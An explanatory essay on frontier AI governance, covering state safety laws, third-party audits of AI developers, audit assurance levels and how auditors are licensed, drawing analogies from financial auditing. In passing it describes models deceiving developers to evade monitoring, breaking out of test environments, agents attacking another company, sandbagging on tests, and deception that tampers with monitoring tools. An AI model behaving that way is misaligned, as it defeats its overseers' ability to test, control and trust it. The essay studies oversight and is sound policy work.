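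| How specific they are | Particular abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons | Measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | No minimum; the company describes its approach |
| What happens when a model reaches one | Anthropic adds the required safeguards, or restricts the model until it can | The company goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin | Whatever the company's framework provides |
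| Who sees them | The public | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The public, with some redactions |

The EU's experts copied the basic idea of company safety frameworks and tightened it by naming the risks and asking for a safety margin. They may have been too optimistic about the margin, since Anthropic had already found that it could not calculate one with confidence. California also copied the idea, but without its substance. Its definition of a catastrophe sets how large a disaster a company must plan for, but not how likely a disaster must be before the company has to hold back a model.

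Company frameworks contained little about reporting accidents to governments, so legislators added most of the incident-reporting rules themselves, as they had long done for other industries. The EU Code's deadlines largely match the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

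California defines an incident much more narrowly than the EU does. If someone steals a frontier model's numerical parameters, the developer has to report the theft to California only if it leads to death or injury. The EU Code counts the theft itself as an incident. The Californian committee's analysis shows that California's narrower definition was deliberate, because amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm.

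This definition makes the law a weak warning system, because OpenAI might not have had to tell California about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack caused no known injuries or billion-dollar losses. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute.

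### Trust but verify

California's approach is called "trust but verify", after a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan often quoted during arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, explains the approach most fully. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

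This is a sensible division of labour while nobody knows which safeguards work best, but SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. Reagan's 1987 missile treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory. SB 53 does not set up an inspection programme and no longer includes audits, though California's officials can read incident reports and summaries, hear from whistleblowers and take a company to court. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs stronger means of evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. They also list basic questions that California has yet to settle, including how detailed a framework should be.

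The people who wrote the report know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. Another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These moves spread a small field's methods, as Pillsbury's course for food inspectors did, and make disagreement about the basic approach less likely.

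Other states have already copied California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Some of New York's rules are stricter. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers when the law takes effect in January 2027.

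Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Developers must publish a framework, update it every year and release reports on new models, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The state also requires annual outside audits, which California had considered and abandoned.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models adequately safe. Its new policy allows for a delay mainly when Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

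Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules for everyone, but American politics had moved towards competition and economic growth. OpenAI had already taken a similar position in April 2025, when it wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

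Chris Painter of METR, an evaluator that had seen a draft of the new policy, told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but took it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company, so it loses most of its value if the company withdraws it because of competition.

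Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for a single company. It is also a good argument for a common minimum that binds all developers, which SB 53 does not provide. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

SB 53 may never have covered the pause promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California law, and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Any developer can likewise keep its strongest promises out of the document that the state enforces, and has a reason to, because promising more under SB 53 creates more ways to break the law.

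Even an unchanged framework can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself, whereas a regulator can clarify the meaning of the rules it writes.

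Developers should arguably be able to revise their frameworks easily. If the law had frozen Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would have had to keep using a safety margin it no longer believed in. The EU Code allows changes too, but the developer must send the new version to the AI Office with its reasons, and the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework contains. A power company that finds a reliability standard too expensive has to persuade both the industry's voters and FERC to change it. That can take years, which is too slow for AI models that change every few months.

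California could let developers strengthen their frameworks quickly, but require notice and official approval for changes that weaken them. No state agency is currently responsible for deciding whether a framework is good enough. Starting in January 2027, the Department of Technology will advise each year on which models and developers the law should cover, but only the Legislature can act on that advice.

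## The financial audit as a model for auditing AI developers

California can penalise a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but only if someone notices the violation. Illinois added a yearly outside audit to detect such violations. People who propose these audits usually have financial audits in mind. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the wording of the Illinois bill, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms.

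### From railway shareholders to the securities laws

Building a railway took far more money than its managers had, so thousands of shareholders had to trust accounts they did not keep. In 1849 committees of shareholders found that George Hudson, who ran several of Britain's largest railways, had paid dividends out of capital to make his lines look profitable. British law already required railways to have auditors, but these were usually shareholders with no training in accounts. Also in 1849, the Great Western Railway brought in an accountant, William Deloitte, to help with its audit.

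Brundage and colleagues link the rise of modern auditing to the foreign funding of American railways. British investors sent accountants across the Atlantic to check on their investments, and the London firm Price Waterhouse opened a New York office in 1890.

Accountants organised themselves long before governments told them how to audit. A society in Edinburgh received a royal charter in 1854, and in 1917 the Federal Reserve published guidance, drafted by the American profession, on auditing balance sheets. The economist George Benston reported in "The Value of the SEC's Accounting Disclosure Requirements" (1969) that 82 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had an outside audit in 1926.

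After the crash of 1929, Congress made independent audits compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extended the requirement to the annual accounts of listed companies. Congress considered using government auditors but left the work to private firms.

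The new laws said little about what an auditor had to do, and a fraud soon exposed this gap. In 1938 investigators discovered that the president of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented a trading business, with forged invoices for goods supposedly held in Canadian warehouses. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Price Waterhouse, the company's auditor, had checked the paperwork but, as was normal, had not inspected the stock or written to the supposed customers. In 1939 the profession told auditors to start doing both.

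Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts in partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a national overseer of auditors, the PCAOB. The act also requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. These controls are the routines that prevent or catch mistakes in the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on them.

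This made audits more expensive. Financial Executives International, whose members had to pay, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. But the change also required auditors to examine how a company produced its figures, the part of the financial audit that people most often want to copy for AI.

### From payroll to data centres

Accountants had already applied their methods to technology by then. Suppose 500 employers use the same payroll company. Each employer's auditor needs to know that the payroll figures are reliable, but the payroll company does not want 500 visits. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70, a standard under which one auditor could examine such a company's controls and write a report for all the others. SAS 70 solved much the same problem as the single quality certificate had for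 British factories.

Data centres and software companies then began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certificate existed. SAS 70 covered only controls that affected customers' financial reporting, so a company could have a favourable report and poor protection against hackers. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 and introduced a separate report, SOC 2, for technology companies.

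A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. Its managers describe the system and claim that their controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and an accountant gives an opinion on the claim. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year. For example, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during that time and check how quickly the company closed their accounts.

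AI developers already buy SOC 2 reports from accountants. Anthropic lists one beside its ISO certificates, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers typically disclose such documents on "trust centre" web pages. A hospital can learn from a SOC 2 report how well a developer protects patient records, but not whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. Buyers should be wary of treating the report as evidence of more than it covers, as they did with SAS 70.

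### What accountants mean by their terms

Suppose the managers of the kettle company state that it made a profit of £20 million last year. The audit of that claim is an attestation, so the managers remain responsible for the figure and the auditor only concludes whether it is fair. If she had prepared the accounts herself, she would be checking her own work.

The auditor does not have to find every mistake. A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many auditors start with an initial threshold of about 5 per cent of profit before tax, which is £1 million here. The SEC warned in 1999 that a smaller error can also be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

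The amount of work the auditor does depends on the level of assurance she gives. For the company's half-year figures, she might give *limited assurance*. She questions the managers, compares the figures with last year's and reports that she found nothing to suggest a material misstatement. For the annual accounts she gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. She counts kettles in the warehouse, asks the bank to confirm the balance, tests a sample of invoices and states positively that the accounts are fair.

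Sampling saves an auditor a lot of work. If 5 per cent of the invoices were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 at random without finding a wrong one would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. So if all 59 are correct, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

Finally, accountants distinguish error from fraud. A clerk who enters an invoice twice has made an error, and ordinary checks will often find it. A sales director who invents a customer will also forge the evidence, as the president of McKesson & Robbins did. Auditors must plan for both, but they are much better at finding errors. In its 2024 study of fraud by employees and managers, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that external audits had uncovered 3 per cent of cases and tip-offs 43 per cent. Many of those frauds were too small for an auditor of the accounts to look for, so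 the figure understates how good auditors are at finding fraud. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" because the public tends to expect an audit to rule out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

Brundage and colleagues apply these ideas to AI developers. They compare the accounts to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. They compare the internal controls to the measures that keep the model safe and secure and to the records of how the developer used its computing power. They also want auditors to judge a developer against outside standards, because a company could pass a check of its own claims by claiming very little.

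### Four levels of assurance

Accountants mostly work with two levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four for AI, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss |
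|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with filters on or off, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Hidden projects and sophisticated fraud |
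| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, comparable to what large companies paid for the new work on internal controls after Enron.

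The scope widens from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3 because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company. An auditor might clear the public chatbot while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The developer might connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit. Or it might secure its customers' accounts very well but keep the model itself on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could take it and run it without safeguards.

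The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. It calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice because, in January 2026, only a few outside reviews had reached it. One was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. In the best pilots by then, outsiders had tested models through an interface, sometimes with the safeguards reduced, seen a few documents and some of the models' written reasoning, and interviewed one member of staff. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 review an audit.

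AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that do not yet work at the necessary scale. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of a developer's computing power, using records the developer could not forge. At AAL-4, the chips would have to generate proof of what they had run, and auditors would destroy some of them to look for tampering. Auditors would also need access to a developer's most valuable secrets without being able to leak them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a system for this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

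The paper said that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic, especially for AAL-4, which also needs governments to take part.

The levels only roughly match the accountants' two. AAL-1 resembles the half-year review. At AAL-2, as in an audit of annual accounts, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. But she also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, which an auditor of annual accounts may not simply do. In this respect, AAL-2, the next goal for AI, would still give the public less protection than shareholders are supposed to get.

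### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims it established before release that its new coding assistant cannot reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack.

At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks. She receives several versions of the assistant, including one with its filters off, and gives them hacking exercises that the developer has never seen. She reads the developer's summary of its own tests and asks who approved the release. If she finds nothing alarming, she can report that in three weeks of testing through the interface, she found no evidence that the assistant can reliably help with novel attacks.

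She could easily be wrong. The developer may have run 20 tests and summarised only the 14 that went well. The assistant might do better with prompts she had no time to find, or it might have recognised the exercises as tests and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. She also has little assurance that customers will get the version she tested.

At AAL-2, the auditor has several months. She repeats some of the developer's tests and finds in the logs the six tests that the summary left out. She removes all the safeguards and uses her access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging. She compares statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the released one to check that they are the same model. She also takes the release checklist to the people who signed it and asks what they had seen when they signed.

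The auditor can now report that she reproduced the developer's results and say whether the developer followed its release procedure. But she will probably miss a stronger hacking model trained by another team if it appears in none of the records she received. The reproduced results also do not prove the original claim without the kind of argument that a safety case supplies.

### Auditors on the payroll

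Most large companies also employ their own auditors. Internal audit became a discipline in the 1930s. Its main protection is that the head of internal audit reports to the board, so managers cannot easily suppress a bad finding. Internal auditors work at the company all year and can see more than external auditors.

Gomez and colleagues divide the work internal auditors could do at an AI developer into three layers. The first is the model, including whether the tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and user monitoring, and the third is the company's decision-making, such as who can delay a release. Findings about the model go out of date fastest and require the rarest skills, while decision procedures change slowly and auditors already know how to examine them.

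An annual audit plan, like yearly certification visits, would have trouble keeping up with frequent releases. The paper cites roughly 110 days between major releases and suggests reviewing different layers at different intervals. It also favours a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then decide how much secret material each specialist sees.

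The EU Code of Practice gives developers a reason to consider this kind of audit. It requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they handle systemic risk adequately, but lets them decide who. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide controls or whether developers followed their safety frameworks.

### What an Illinois auditor must examine

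Illinois will soon require that kind of check under SB 315. The state's Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Act's requirement to have a framework takes effect the same day, so the first auditors will have only a short record of compliance with it to examine. However, the same companies will have followed California's similar rules for two years.

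Much of what the Act requires of an audit resembles the law on company accounts. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, which include a duty for the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the audit report.

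The Act gives the auditor broad access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it. But the developer can make her read the materials on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or copies. The Act does not expressly mention testing models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that she cannot judge compliance without doing both, and a developer with something to hide could argue that "materials" means only documents. The Act permits an audit at AAL-2 but does not clearly require one.

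The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets redacted copies, although the developer must keep the full text until five years after it withdraws the model. The attorney general's office can read the developer's justification for its redactions, but the Act gives the office no clear right to see the removed text.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. This is true of checking whether a developer keeps its promises, but much less true of checking whether those promises are adequate. The developer writes them itself, as in California. The auditor may recommend ways to improve compliance, but the Act does not require her to assess whether the developer's thresholds make sense.

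The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". American accountants have standards by that name, which cover matters such as gathering evidence about a company's accounts. They don't cover how to test a model for hacking skills, and AI auditors have no equivalent standards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It came after several of these companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. The text of the accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

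- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

Listed companies have much the same arrangement for their accounts. National Law Review calls the arrangement familiar and points out that the accord leaves much open. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test a model or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It also does not specify what the board committee should do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

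The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

| | Accounts of a large US listed company | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Whether the accounts are fair and the controls over them work | Whether the developer obeys the Act and its own framework, and how good its controls are | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended |
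| Standards for the audit | Detailed national standards | "Generally accepted" standards, which do not yet exist for AI | None so far; the companies will meet to develop standards and best practices |
| Who sees the result | The public sees the auditor's opinion | The public and the state see a redacted report | The board committee |
| If the company does not comply | The SEC can take action | Civil penalties | No legal consequence |

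Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters reports that the White House announced that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

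The companies therefore had four weeks to find an auditor, and a newly hired auditor could spend her first month without minimum standards to audit against. She could use that month to learn how the company works, and might help improve the draft standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge controls she helped design, one of the problems Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

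### No agreed measure and no closing date

Two competent accountants who audit the kettle company should arrive at nearly the same profit. They measure it in pounds and follow the same rules on when a sale counts. They can also cross-check the books, because each transaction appears in two places and outsiders such as the bank hold matching records.

AI evaluators have no such common measure. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators differ on which threats to consider, how to score the results and what counts as a dangerous ability, and that they often do not write down what a model must do to pass. A threshold such as 5 per cent is hard to apply to safety, so materiality becomes a matter of opinion. Outside records are also scarce, although a data centre's log of the computing power a developer used might one day serve as independent evidence, as a bank statement does in a financial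 audit.

Sampling also works less well in AI audits. The 59 invoices are informative because the auditor picks them at random and each error affects only its own invoice. Attackers do not choose their requests at random, which is also why failure rates transfer poorly to AI.

A financial audit covers a period that has already ended. If a company's year ends on 31 December, nothing it does in February will change how much it sold the previous year, so the auditor can take her time. An AI developer can change its model, its filters or the tools it connects to on any day. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the model's behaviour automatically and continuously. This plan is sensible, but only the governance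 check closely resembles a financial audit.

Advocates of AI audits can reply that accounting standards also came after auditing began. Deloitte was checking the Great Western's books in 1849, but Parliament did not prescribe a standard form for railway accounts until 1868. American companies had to have audits from 1933, but the profession's committee on accounting rules issued its first bulletins only in 1939. Before that, auditors had to judge accounts that treated basic costs, such as wear on machinery, differently from one company to another. Their disagreements showed which rules the profession needed. If investors had waited for complete standards, they would have gone without audits for decades.

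This is a good answer to the lack of an agreed measure, and a reason to begin AI audits now. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the closing date, since railway accounts had one from the start. Victorian auditors also already had money as a unit and double-entry bookkeeping as a method. When they were wrong, investors lost their savings, whereas a missed danger in an AI model could kill people.

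The analogy works best for internal controls. An auditor can use methods familiar to accountants to establish whether a developer followed its release procedure, whether the safety team saw the test results and whether anyone overruled the team. Even an Illinois audit limited to these checks would give the public more information than it has now.

American accounting rules also developed because an official body could insist on them. The SEC had the legal power to write the rules itself, and in 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used methods without substantial authoritative support. The profession began issuing its bulletins the next year. Nobody has similar power over AI audits. Illinois names no body to write the standards its auditors must follow, and the accord leaves the task to the companies. The standing board that Manheim and colleagues proposed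 in 2024 could write the standards. Without such a board, each auditor will have to negotiate what a thorough audit includes with the developer that hired her.

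## Who may audit, who pays, and who checks the auditors

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, and can replace them the next year if they dislike the report. Listed companies hire their auditors in much the same way, but American accountants need a state licence, and a national body inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors do not yet face comparable licensing or inspection. The nearest existing arrangement is the supervision of bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

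### Who checks a certifier

Schellman, a certifier, audited its client Anthropic and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, had accredited Schellman. An accreditation body's assessors review a certifier's files and watch its staff carry out some audits. Accreditation bodies also assess one another through an international association, so that countries can accept each other's certificates.

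The client pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so both earn fees from the organisations they judge. The EU reduces this conflict of interest for accreditation bodies by allowing each member state only one, which may not make a profit. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete. A certifier can work without accreditation if its customers accept that.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifiers of every kind of management system. For example, a certifier may not advise a client on the system it will certify, and the people who carried out an audit may not make the final decision on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it as the criteria for assessing a certifier (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006*, 2025).

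About four of the 31 pages in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) set out rules on competence. These rules separate general from specific technical knowledge, require certifiers to show evidence of their staff's knowledge and experience, and cover the use of outside experts. The standard links the specific criteria to this certification market being new. About 14 pages deal with how long an audit should take, including worked examples. This level of detail makes sense because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way for them to save money is to send an auditor for fewer days.

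ISO/IEC 42006 keeps the existing overseers and most of the existing rules, and it lets certifiers retrain the auditors they already have. An auditor who judges an impact assessment needs to know how developers train and test models, but does not need to be able to test a model. The standard came out six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so ANAB had to accredit the first certifiers without the final text.

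### Registers, licences and lists

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a register, and from January 2029 nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Nine days later, an executive order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

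To register, auditors tell the state which certifications they hold, which services they offer and what procedure they follow, citing standards such as ISO's. Registration is closer to a business filing than a professional examination. Accountants, ISO certifiers and specialists in testing models could all apply.

The law's rules of conduct for auditors resemble those in accounting. An auditor may not take work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, and may not evaluate her own earlier work. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. This rule will be inconvenient because the field is small and people often move between developers and evaluators, but that movement is probably also a reason to have the rule.

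The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" with state credentials. Transparency Coalition reports that the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to write their standards and procedures. An earlier version would have had a commission of industry experts, academics and officials write the standards. Its sponsors cited electrical standards and the LEED rating for green buildings as models, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

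California will regulate auditors, but neither of its laws requires developers to get an audit. Mondaq notes that an audit can still help reduce liability for harm. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, although there are no agreed standards for AI audits.

Virginia has postponed the choice. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license AI verifiers, under an existing agency or a new one, and to recommend a law. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

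CERT-In, the Indian government's computer-emergency team, already approves firms to carry out cybersecurity audits, and the guidelines it published on 4 November 2026 assign AI audits to the same firms. Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), an article that also promotes its publisher's compliance software, describes four tiers of risk. A company scores each system from one to four on eight factors, such as autonomy and the seriousness of possible harm. Systems in the lowest tier need only an internal review. Those in higher tiers need an independent audit by an approved firm at least once a year, and those in the top tier also need continuous monitoring. If nobody can reliably stop a system, it moves to a higher tier whatever its score.

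| Scheme | How an auditor qualifies | Existing or new profession | Does anyone have to hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Registers and follows rules of conduct | Existing professions, of any kind | No |
| California, SB 813 | Meets standards that working groups have yet to write | New | No |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Undecided | Probably new | No |
| India, CERT-In | Is on the government's list of security auditors | Existing security auditors | Unclear, because the guidelines give no starting date or clear legal basis |

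India's approach is the quickest, and it suits questions such as whether an outsider can trick an AI assistant into disclosing company data. But the guidelines cover nine subjects, including bias, explainability and human oversight. A firm that qualified for the list through network penetration testing may know very little about whether a loan system treats women fairly.

### What California's experts recommended

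Newsom's executive order also convened four experts, and the state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* attributes the recommendations to the panel. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) instead credits them to the Government Operations Agency, which consulted the experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

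The report proposes replacing most of the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or lacked the necessary skill. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers itself instead of letting developers hire them.

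The licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. This would be an improvement on Illinois, where regulators will receive only redacted audit reports.

One of the four experts, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, has long argued for something similar. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and companies buy regulation from the one they prefer. Private regulators can hire scarce specialists and change their methods quickly. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient one, which is presumably why the California report raises the idea of assignment.

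None of this is binding yet. In late November, Newsom announced that his staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Polluting factories there had to get a yearly environmental audit, and each hired its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to try an alternative, and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013).

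They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected 233 for new rules, which ran for two years. Under these rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory had no hold over her pay
- engineers from technical colleges went back to some factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements
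- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

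Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the problem with the old system was its incentives rather than dishonest or incompetent auditors. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their reports to please paying clients, and that changing the rules can largely stop it. It is weaker evidence for the effect of any single change, because it tested assignment, pooled pay and re-checks together. An AI audit regime that copied only the pooled pay might get a much smaller effect.

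Re-checking would also be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult even to construct an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers intend. Two AI evaluators could both be honest and still disagree about whether a model could help a hacker. An overseer could more easily re-check factual findings, such as whether the auditor ran the tests she reported and whether the developer gave her the version it later released.

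### Boeing's in-house certifiers

A manufacturer can also employ the people who check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of the industry's engineers approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers of its own. For many years it appointed these engineers individually and supervised them directly. A 2005 rule allowed a manufacturer to run its own approval unit and to choose and manage the unit's members.

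Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In 2016, two years before the first crash, Boeing surveyed the members of its approval unit. Of those who replied, 39 per cent reported feeling undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives' transportation committee later released the figures. Boeing therefore had a warning before the crashes, but a survey of feelings at one company cannot show that pressure caused them, and there is no comparable figure for engineers whom the FAA supervised directly.

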